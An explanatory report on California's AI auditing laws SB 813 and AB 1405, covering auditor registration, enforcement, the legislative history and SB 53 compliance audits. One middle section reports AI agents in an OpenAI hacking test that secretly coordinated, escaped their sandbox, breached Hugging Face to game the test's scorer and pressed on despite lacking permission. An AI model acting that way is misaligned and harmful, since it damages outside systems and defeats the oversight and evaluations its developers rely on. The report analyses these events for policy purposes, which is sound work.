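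GovOps can remove an auditor from the registry for a violation, but it must first give the auditor written notice of the reasons and a reasonable opportunity to "cure or contest" the removal. An auditor can easily correct an outdated entry or a report that left out its limitations. Other violations are harder to undo. If Ridgeline had assigned Ortiz while the 12-month bar applied, it could offer to have someone else repeat her part of the audit, but Larkspur might already have shown the report to customers. GovOps will have to decide when a correction is sufficient.

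Removal would be a heavy penalty for a firm that does only covered AI audits, since it could no longer legally sell them. For a large consultancy with other business, removal would mostly damage its reputation. The law does not specify how long removal lasts or whether the same people may register again under a new company name.

GovOps can also refer a violation to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. But AB 1405 provides no fine for the Attorney General to seek, so the penalty would have to come from another statute, perhaps California's general law against unlawful business practices. By comparison, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets the Attorney General seek a civil penalty from large frontier developers.

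AB 1405 creates no new private right to sue. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that only one of the session's AI and privacy bills, SB 1119 on companion chatbots, gives individuals such a right. The rest leave enforcement to state agencies or the Attorney General. A company that paid for a worthless audit could presumably still sue the auditor for breach of contract.

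GovOps depends on reports, and auditors' own employees are an important source of them. A registered auditor may not prevent an employee from using the GovOps complaint channel or from giving information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information indicates that the auditor violated AB 1405. An employment contract cannot override these protections, and the auditor may not retaliate. A junior employee at Ridgeline who learned that the firm had secretly used Ortiz could report it despite having signed a confidentiality agreement.

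These protections cover reports about the auditor, not the auditee. If the same employee discovered and revealed that Larkspur had released a dangerous model, AB 1405 would protect her only if the auditor had also broken its own duties, for example by leaving the discovery out of the report. The law also does not protect disclosures to journalists.

### Auditing without registering

Section 11549.82.5 forbids anyone to "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without registering. Read literally, this could apply to a developer's own compliance staff, because the definition of a covered AI audit does not require an outside auditor. Those staff could not register, since the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. It is very unlikely that legislators meant to stop companies from checking their own compliance, so the sensible reading is that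 the ban applies only to outside auditors. GovOps could confirm this in a regulation.

The law also makes a potentially large exception. It must not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" an audit required by another law that becomes operative before AB 1405's "effective dates". This may matter for SB 1119, which Newsom signed a day after AB 1405. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits. If that requirement becomes operative early enough, its auditors might never have to register. On a narrower reading, the exception protects only audits already under way when the registry opens. The phrase "effective dates" does not settle the matter, because AB 1405 becomes law in 2027 but its main duties start in 2029.

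AB 1405 specifies no penalty for an auditor who is clearly subject to the ban but ignores it. The clauses on complaints, investigation, removal and referral all concern a "registered AI auditor", and GovOps cannot remove someone who never registered. The ordinary accountancy rules are much stricter. Practicing public accountancy in California without a valid permit or a practice privilege is a crime, according to CalMatters' *AB 1175* (2025).

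The ban may still have some effect, because careful companies will want a registered auditor, especially if they hope to use the audit in court, and the Attorney General might be able to act under the law on unlawful business practices. But the express procedure for removing auditors who break a rule doesn't apply to those who never register. The Legislature has until 2029 to add a penalty.

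## How did the two bills change before they were signed?

Both bills were introduced on 21 February 2025. McNerney's original text for SB 813, which CalMatters reproduces, would have required occupational therapists to keep patient records for ten years instead of seven. On 26 March, he replaced it with a plan for private organizations to certify AI systems. Certification would have protected AI companies from lawsuits. Over the next 17 months, legislators weakened that protection and then removed it. They also added a state commission to the bill and later removed it. AB 1405 kept its aim, but many of its rules changed.

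### The liability shield of March 2025

In the March 2025 draft of SB 813, California's Attorney General would designate one or more "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would submit a plan explaining how it would audit developers, which dangers it would look for and what it would do if a certified product later went wrong. The dangers included cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and models that act autonomously or escape their developer's control. The Attorney General could not modify a plan.

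The March 2025 draft gave certified developers an affirmative defense, which defeats a lawsuit even if the other side proves its case. Suppose that a household robot running a model from Larkspur, the invented developer in the example above, injures a child. The family proves in court that Larkspur skipped an obvious safety test. Under ordinary negligence law, the family would have a strong case. Under the draft, Larkspur could win by showing that it held a valid certificate on the day of the injury, unless the family could prove intentional misconduct.

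The Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity" in its April 2025 analysis. It pointed out that the defense would protect anyone sued over a certified product, including companies that had merely bought it. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. The committee added that the draft gave companies a reason not to look for dangers, since a company that knew of none could hardly have caused harm on purpose.

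The bill's sponsor, which in California means the outside group that promotes a bill rather than the legislator who authors it, was Fathom, an AI policy organization. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations could qualify as MROs and counted itself among them, so the bill could have given its own sponsor a valuable state designation. The main check on an MRO's independence was a yearly audit of its board and funding, which the MRO would carry out itself.

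Fathom's main argument was that private experts could update their standards faster than a government could. In the Senate floor analysis of January 2026, it compared its model to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting rules, and to LEED, a certification scheme for green buildings. The accounting comparison is weaker than it looks, because an MRO would have both written standards and decided who met them, while the board writes rules and leaves the auditing to others.

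The Judiciary Committee feared a "race to the bottom", in which MROs would lower their standards to attract clients. Fathom later predicted a "race to the top", in which developers would use certificates to win customers. The shield made the committee's fear more plausible, because a certificate would have given the same protection in court whichever MRO issued it. A developer that mainly wanted legal protection would therefore have had a strong incentive to choose the most lenient MRO.

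Consumer and child advocates opposed the draft mostly because of its liability shield. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity Action gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. If an MRO had certified the drone's software, they argued, the developer would owe the victims nothing unless it had meant to hit the plane. The three groups also objected to giving private bodies a government job, and noted that the draft seemed to require the Attorney General to designate at least one MRO even if no applicant was good enough.

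The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers, and that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted California to rely on established standards bodies and feared that MROs would leave out industry's views.

### A weaker protection, then none

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10–0 on 29 April 2025, after McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption. A court must accept such a presumption until someone produces evidence against it. In the robot case, because Larkspur held a certificate, the court would begin by assuming that the company took reasonable care. The family could then introduce evidence of the skipped test. If the court found that this evidence contradicted the presumption, the certificate would no longer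 protect Larkspur and the case would continue.

The presumption protected only developers, so the usual rules would apply to a company that bought a certified product. It also gave developers much less protection than the original defense, since people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway. Its main effect might have been to discourage some people from suing.

Other amendments clarified that MROs would certify particular models and applications, not whole companies, and required the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules. The Senate Appropriations Committee then held the bill on 23 May, and it did not advance further that year.

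McNerney revived SB 813 on 5 January 2026 without any protection from lawsuits. The new draft renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs). It also moved the power to designate them from the Attorney General to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which the Government Operations Agency would establish. Commissioners could not work for an AI developer or own shares in one, except through a fund. IVOs would still write their own plans, certify AI products and withdraw certificates from those that fell short.

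This draft addressed the main objection to the 2025 bill but removed the strongest reason for a developer to seek certification. TechNet complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives". The Judiciary Committee had suggested in 2025 that public trust might be enough of an incentive, which is plausible for a company selling to hospitals or governments but less so for one whose customers never ask about safety testing. The Senate passed the bill on 27 January by 31 votes to 7.

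### The commission that never met

The next rewrite, on 16 June 2026, reversed Fathom's original idea that private certifiers would write the standards. The commission would now write them, and auditors would apply them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the standards would have two levels, with a minimum for legal compliance and an advanced level for IVOs to apply.

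The commission now belonged to the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which was due to open on 1 July. Two of the commission's seven seats went to companies that develop or use AI, whereas the January draft had barred developers' employees from serving.

Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, supported the new draft on condition that the Legislature could choose some of the members, because the Governor appointed nearly all of them. McNerney gave one appointment each to the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee. The Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not know enough to judge standards for medicine, banking, transport and every other field that uses AI. The criticism was fair, though the draft provided for expert working groups. TechNet warned that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing similar but distinct schemes, so a developer might face conflicting definitions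 of best practice.

California's Department of Technology also had "serious concerns," according to an Assembly Appropriations Committee analysis on CalMatters. SB 53 already requires the department to recommend updates to the legal definitions for frontier AI, and the department expected the commission to produce competing advice. The committee also noted that the bill placed the commission in an agency that was in its first year of operation, and it expected the work to cost tens of millions of dollars.

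On 24 August, six days before the final votes, McNerney's amendments removed the commission and both levels of standards. The bill's official history gives no reason, but the cost and the department's objections may well have contributed. GovOps would write criteria for the IVOs that assess AI, and the state would no longer set standards for the AI itself.

Another set of amendments on 26 August changed the definition of a covered AI audit. Two days earlier, the bill had defined it as a check of whether an AI system met the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements necessary to comply with state law. The new definition refers only to the internal controls, processes or systems that compliance requires. If a law required household robots to be safe around children, an auditor would have had to find out whether Larkspur's robot was safe enough under the first definition,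 but could concentrate on whether Larkspur had the required safeguards and procedures under the second. The amendments also added the ban on paying an IVO according to its results.

### What an audit is worth in court

In July 2026, an amendment that McNerney had agreed to in the Assembly privacy committee restored SB 813's effect on lawsuits. The amendment remains in the final law as section 8898.4(b), which covers lawsuits over harm from AI. If an auditor followed a standard "identified" under SB 813, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

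This is far weaker than either protection in the 2025 drafts. In the robot case, Larkspur could tell the jury that an outside auditor had checked its procedures. The family could reply that the audit was two years old or that the auditor had never examined the robot. The jury would decide how much the audit mattered, without first assuming that Larkspur had been careful.

The clause could also help the family. An audit report under AB 1405 must include the audit's results, so it might show that the robot's emergency stop had failed. If Larkspur read the report and did nothing, the report could be the family's best evidence. A company that commissions an audit for legal protection therefore takes a risk if it does not plan to act on the findings.

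Legislators loosened the wording on 24 August. In the July version, the audit had to be "on the system or model" and follow a standard that the commission had published. For each standard, the commission had to name any state law and the type of AI it applied to. The amendments dropped "on the system or model" and replaced "published" with "identified". Read literally, the clause might now cover an audit of some other Larkspur product, although a jury would have little reason to give that audit weight.

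The Business Software Alliance objected the next day that the bill did not specify who identifies a standard, by what process, or how a court should decide whether the standard fits the AI system in the case. The association is right. GovOps must "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes the criteria for IVOs, and its working groups must gather views on identifying standards. On a broad reading, any standard that GovOps considers would qualify, even one it rejects. On a narrow reading, there may be no qualifying standards, because GovOps is only deciding who is fit to be an IVO, and a standard for judging an auditor's independence does not explain how to audit an AI system.

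The association's other objection, that companies would feel pressure to buy audits in case someone sued them, has a better answer. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent plaintiffs, gave it in April 2025 while opposing the original shield. They wrote that courts can already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards, and that a company can already argue that doing so fulfilled its duty of care. If so, Larkspur could show the jury its audit even without section 8898.4(b), and if it had no audit, the family could ask why its competitors had bought one. Ordinary negligence law would therefore create the pressure even without the section, and the pressure would grow as audits became more common.

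However, this answer does not help with bad audits. A judge can normally exclude evidence that has no real bearing on a case, but when a statute declares a type of evidence relevant, the judge has less freedom to exclude a careless audit that followed an obscure standard. GovOps could reduce the problem by publishing a list of the standards it has identified and the kinds of AI each one suits. SB 813 does not clearly require such a list, but it does not prohibit one.

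### AB 1405: from enrollment to registration

Bauer-Kahan's first version would have required auditors to "enroll" with GovOps from 1 January 2027, but only for audits that a California statute required an independent third party to perform. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in July 2025 that no such requirement existed yet, so if none had passed by 2027, nobody would have needed to enroll. The final law applies to outside audits of the controls a company needs for legal compliance, whether or not the audit is compulsory.

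The bill was still in the Senate Appropriations Committee in the summer of 2026. By then McNerney and Bauer-Kahan had announced that they would work together, with McNerney's commission writing the standards and Bauer-Kahan's registry listing the auditors. SB 813 was to take effect only if AB 1405 became law. The August amendments removed the state standards, so registered auditors will have to find suitable ones elsewhere. The final SB 813 does not depend on AB 1405.

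The marked-up summaries on CalMatters show that the amendments delayed the registry by two years, to 2029, and dropped a rule barring auditors from taking a job with an auditee for 12 months after finishing an audit. The Judiciary Committee had described that rule as a way to prevent "possible collusion". Its removal weakened the bill and came with no official explanation. The rule was in tension with California's strong protection of people's freedom to change jobs, and the original draft had to expressly override part of that law.

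The 2025 draft also listed when an auditor could disclose an auditee's confidential information, such as in response to a subpoena or an official inquiry from a regulator. The summary of the final law does not mention this rule.

Other amendments made the bill stricter. The 2025 draft let GovOps collect complaints about auditors and share them with other agencies, but gave it no express power to investigate a complaint or remove an auditor. The final law gives it both powers and lets it write regulations. Auditors must also register before they advertise or sell a covered audit, whereas the first version required enrollment only before they conducted one.

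Accountants gained their separate track in the final amendments, but their gains in SB 813 did not last. The June 2026 draft gave a commission seat to the president of the California Board of Accountancy, and the July draft gave it to a practicing accountant with experience in AI. Legislators eliminated that seat when they removed the commission from the bill. On 26 August, they also removed accountants as a separate group from the list of people GovOps should consult, though GovOps can still consult them as AI auditors.

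AB 1405 had no registered opponents when the Assembly privacy committee considered it on 1 April 2025. The Business Software Alliance had sent only a letter of concern, writing that the field lacked auditing standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. By 1 July, the Alliance, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer and Communications Industry Association all opposed the bill. An industry coalition that included TechNet argued that the bill's whistleblower protections duplicated existing law and might confuse employees about where to report.

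The association's point about professional conduct is an odd reason to oppose a bill that set rules for auditors' conduct. It makes more sense as an argument that the rules should come from international standards bodies, as the association prefers.

Some of the groups that opposed SB 813 in 2025 supported AB 1405. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy endorsed AB 1405 in April, and TechEquity Action had done so by July. Both wanted outside audits of AI but did not want an audit to excuse a company from paying for the harm it caused.

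### Who opposed which draft, and how the votes went

CalMatters lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Attorneys of California as opponents of SB 813 alongside the text of the final law. That is misleading, because the list combines positions on several drafts. Legislative staff recorded these opponents at four stages:

| Date | Main features of the draft | Recorded opponents |
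|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2025 | MROs and the affirmative defense | Consumer Attorneys of California, Children's Advocacy Institute, California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, Tech Equity Action, California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress |
| 23 January 2026 | Commission and IVO certificates, with no liability protection | The same seven, plus the Abundance Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation |
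| 1 July 2026 | Commission and two levels of standards | TechNet, Valley Industry and Commerce Association; Chamber of Commerce unless amended |
| 30 August 2026 | GovOps criteria for IVOs | Business Software Alliance |

The January list may not be accurate. It still includes the Consumer Attorneys, although the shield they had attacked had been removed, and it gives no new argument from them. They may have objected to private certification in general, or staff may have carried the name over. The same analysis repeated a cost estimate for the deleted presumption, so parts of it were out of date.

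None of the civil-society opponents appears on the July or August lists, most likely because the shield had been removed. Their absence does not mean that they came to support the bill. The supporters listed at the end were Anthropic, Encode and Fathom.

On 30 August 2026 the Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 37 to 0. The Senate has 40 seats, so most of the seven senators who had voted against the January draft must have changed their minds or left. The Assembly had been more divided on 24 August, when 18 members voted against suspending a procedural rule for the bill.

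AB 1405 met more resistance than SB 813, passing the Senate by 29 votes to 10 and receiving final approval in the Assembly by 60 to 6. The Senate votes may have differed because SB 813 is voluntary for AI evaluators, whereas AB 1405 makes it illegal from 2029 to sell a compliance audit without registering.

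## What events surrounded the signing, from the OpenAI agent incident to the AskCA assistant?

In his signing statement, as Fox-Sowell quoted it, Newsom referred to "the concerns raised in recent incidents" but named none. He probably meant incidents involving AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nine days after the signing, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom had spent recent weeks responding to several such incidents. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organizations' systems. The best documented case is the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

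In a release from his office, Sen. Jerry McNerney said that "just this week we learned" that the most powerful AI systems, teamed with agents, threaten humanity. It is unclear what news he meant, but it was probably something newer than the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had admitted seven weeks earlier. On 7 September, two days before the signing, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged its agents had also used a German wiki to coordinate. The next day, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described a warning from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. On the day of the signing, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) covered an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about agents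 that might earn money and buy their own computing power outside human control.

The wiki fits McNerney's remark about agents, while the two warnings fit his phrase about humanity better. He may well have meant all three.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own account of the incident. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products because it wanted to measure their full capabilities.

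The agents left messages for one another in an internal software service, then used it to get online. They searched outside websites for help with the test, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face using exposed login credentials and previously unknown security flaws. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, also took part.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to investigate the agents' behavior. The two groups counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

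METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out how to produce the test's answers within hours of finding each other, without solving the tasks as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers as legitimate. OpenAI says its own version of the scorer never checked how an agent had got its answer, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. Early reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Fortune (2026), for example, reported on 21 July that the models had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation.

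Some agents read the messages, wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical, and did not take part. Another noted that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but continued after a different agent posted "GO".

Hugging Face was the most affected. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at a service OpenAI has not named. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

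OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents, as the dates in its account and in the coverage by Axios and Forlini show:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message in the internal software service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the messages, and agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
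| 5–8 July | The security team repairs the service, which happens to erase the messages; tests resume and the agents start again |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |

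On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

By the end of July, OpenAI had said that more outside services were affected than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). OpenAI described the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

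### What was still unexplained

OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to the events of 7 to 13 July. That week includes the attack on Hugging Face but excludes the warnings in May and June, most of the security team's response in early July, and the discovery on 19 July. The outside researchers could therefore study what the agents did, but they had much less evidence about why OpenAI's staff had not stopped them.

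The public has to rely on OpenAI for that. The company says the leaders handling the July repair did not know about the messages its other team had seen in May, and that it is still reviewing how this happened. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's technical report omits the exact instructions it gave the agents. Their persistence would be less surprising if they had been told to succeed no matter what.

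OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and METR called this "an excellent precedent". Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut questioned the arrangement in a letter to OpenAI dated the day of the California signing. The letter cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the investigation, and asked whether OpenAI had refused the researchers anything (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). I don't think these reactions conflict, because the researchers saw unusually revealing records but OpenAI chose which week the records came from.

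The letter also asked about the German website, where outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about the posts by June. Blumenthal asked why the company had not disclosed this and gave it until 24 September to answer. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that, inside the company, "related incidents have been happening for a while".

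In October, after the signing, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of them critical, but had taken months to discover or disclose them. Newsom and the Legislature had therefore acted on incomplete information.

### Did the incident cause the laws?

The incident could not have prompted the bills. Both were introduced in February 2025 and concerned AI auditing by that spring, more than a year before the agents left their first message.

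The break-in could have influenced the last few weeks before the final votes on 30 August. OpenAI and the outside researchers had published their reports four days earlier, and some legislators may have found it harder to vote no. But the main August amendments to SB 813 removed the proposed commission and its safety standards, which would be a surprising change if the break-in had frightened the Legislature into tougher regulation. A smaller late amendment, which made cybersecurity lapses a ground for suspending an IVO, is more consistent with such an influence. The timing suggests a connection, but the bill's official history does not record one.

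Even without the incident, Newsom also had little reason to veto the bills. According to Xinhua, when he vetoed a broader bill on frontier AI in 2024, he objected that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings. SB 813 and AB 1405 impose no safety standards on developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported both.

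The incident more plausibly explains how Newsom presented the laws, and perhaps how soon he signed them, since he had until 30 September. Its influence is much clearer in his 18 September order, in which he sought advice on making companies report "loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hackings.

### What an auditor of controls would have examined

Controls auditors routinely check for much of what went wrong at OpenAI. The company already had software that read its models' written reasoning and flagged dangerous plans. The software covered many training runs and most of the coding agents that staff used, but not the tests from which the agents escaped. An auditor with no hacking skills could have found that gap by comparing a list of what OpenAI monitored with a list of what it was running.

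She could also have traced the alert of 27 June to find out who received it, what rule they used to decide that the test could continue, and whether they knew what another team had seen in May. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor could check this by timing the responses to a sample of past alerts.

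OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging but not very strong evidence that it would catch the next incident, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this one. The monitoring may also work less well on newer models. Blumenthal noted in his letter that OpenAI itself had described GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as "less monitorable".

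An audit of controls could have missed other causes. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents in training for cheating to get around obstacles, and that agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Finding such tendencies beforehand would have required studying the models' behavior, which is closer to an IVO's work.

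But the agents escaped during that kind of study. An IVO that tests a powerful model for hacking ability will face the same danger as OpenAI, probably with a smaller security team. GovOps would be wise to ask applicants how they will contain the models they test, as well as how they will measure them.

Neither law would have required an audit of OpenAI, even if both had been in force in July. An audit OpenAI commissioned voluntarily might have counted as a covered AI audit, because SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to address the risks of using its models internally, including that a model gets around oversight. The METR and Redwood investigation probably would not have counted, since it examined the agents' conduct rather than OpenAI's compliance with state law.

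Registration would not necessarily have broadened the investigation, because a registered auditor could also have agreed to look only at 7 to 13 July and left the May and June warnings out of its report.

### AskCA, Poppy and the state's other AI

While Newsom was calling for safeguards, California was rapidly expanding its own use of AI. Fox-Sowell reported that the state had recently launched AskCA, an AI assistant that helps residents navigate government services. State employees were testing Poppy, an assistant the state had developed, and agencies had gained access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

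California had also tightened its rules for companies that want to sell AI to the state. Vendors must address risks such as bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. These requirements make sense for a product that will answer the public's questions, but they have less to do with the danger that appeared in July, when agents took actions nobody had asked for.

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires an agency to have any of these systems audited or to buy only from audited vendors. The laws could still apply if an agency chose to hire an outside auditor. For example, under SB 896, a 2024 California law, state agencies that use generative AI to communicate directly with people about services must disclose it and explain how to reach a human employee. If the state paid a firm to check that AskCA had procedures for this, the work would seem to be a covered AI audit, and the firm would apparently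 have to register from 2029.

Testing whether AskCA gives correct answers probably would not count unless a state law required them to be correct. But disclosing that the assistant is an AI does little to help a resident who misses a deadline because it gave the wrong date.

If GovOps's Department of Technology hired a registered auditor to examine one of its own AI systems, the auditor would be judging part of the agency that can remove auditors from the registry. AB 1405's general rule on independence might cover this, but GovOps could avoid the problem by letting a body outside the agency choose the auditor and receive the report.

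The Department of Technology's inventory of high-risk automated decision systems would be a good place to look for systems worth auditing. It covers software that assists or replaces human judgment in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as decisions about housing, jobs or health care. That definition probably covers a program that helps decide who receives health coverage, but not an assistant that only directs people to the right office.

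## Which California laws could these auditors check compliance with?

The definition of a covered AI audit refers to "compliance with state law" but names no statute. The best clue to the phrase's scope is AB 1405's registration rules, which require each auditor to list the "California laws or regulations" it audits under, according to the chaptered text on CalMatters. State agency regulations therefore seem to count, while federal law and other states' laws do not seem to.

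The phrase is not limited to laws about AI. California's ban on job discrimination, for instance, applies to an employer that sorts applicants with software. But a covered audit examines controls that are "necessary for compliance", and a law that only forbids an outcome may not make any particular control necessary. It is unclear whether a firm is doing a covered audit when it checks that the employer tests its software for bias every quarter, because the employer could in theory avoid discriminating without the tests. The answer is much clearer when a law requires a company to have a procedure, as SB 53 does for developers of the most capable models.

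### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers.

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice would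 fall outside the definition.

A large developer's published framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. These include how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it reviews those safeguards before release, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

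Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

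Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in caused no known injuries, so it would probably have to fit the fourth kind. Lawyers could argue over whether it does, because the agents escaped during a test, but that test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. An auditor could at least check how the developer decided whether to report the incident, and whether it made that decision within 15 days.

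SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their own managers, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An auditor could sample the reports and check that the developer sent the updates.

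SB 53 mentions outside assessors twice. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and its transparency reports must state how far third-party evaluators were involved. Neither provision requires the developer to hire anyone, and it could apparently write that it uses no outside assessors. But if its framework promises an outside test, it must carry out that test, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

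### Testing whether a developer followed its framework

Suppose Ridgeline, the invented audit firm from the earlier example, is checking a model that Larkspur released on 14 March 2029. In its framework, Larkspur promises that staff will give every model 200 hacking tasks before release. If a model solves more than 20%, Larkspur will add a filter and pay outsiders to attack it before releasing the model.

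Ridgeline first determines which version of the framework applied on 14 March. It learns that Larkspur raised the limit from 15% to 20% in February, so it checks whether Larkspur published the change and a justification within 30 days. It also asks for any passages that Larkspur redacted from the public version, which SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years.

Next, Ridgeline turns the framework's promises into questions it can answer. For example, it can easily test whether staff ran the 200 tasks before release. If a promise is too vague to test, such as one to "take cyber risk seriously," Ridgeline should disclose in its report that it could not assess that promise.

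Ridgeline then needs a complete list of Larkspur's frontier models. It should check the list Larkspur provides, for example against computing bills and release announcements, because a model that staff forgot to test may also be missing from the list.

According to the test log, the March model solved 36 of the 200 tasks, or 18%, which is under the limit. But the version listed in the log isn't the one released, because Larkspur kept training the model for three weeks after the test. When staff repeated the test in April, the public version solved 52 tasks, or 26%.

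Whether Larkspur broke its promise depends on whether the later training produced a different model. Larkspur says the training was a minor update. SB 53 requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, so Ridgeline can start by comparing the three weeks of training with Larkspur's criteria.

Finally, Ridgeline reads the transparency report, in which Larkspur told the public that the model was under the limit. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Ridgeline therefore asks who knew about the extra training and when.

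None of this shows whether 20% was a sensible limit. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for violating its own framework but sets no minimum standard for the framework's limits. A cautious lawyer might advise Larkspur to promise less next year, which would make compliance easier and the audit less informative.

### The audit requirement that SB 53 lost

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried to require outside audits in an earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have made developers of the largest models adopt safeguards against critical harms and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. Developers would have had to publish a redacted audit report and send a copy to the Attorney General. GovOps would have written binding rules for the audits.

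Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes in its July 2025 analysis of AB 1405, he argued that a law limited to the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He did not single out the audit requirement.

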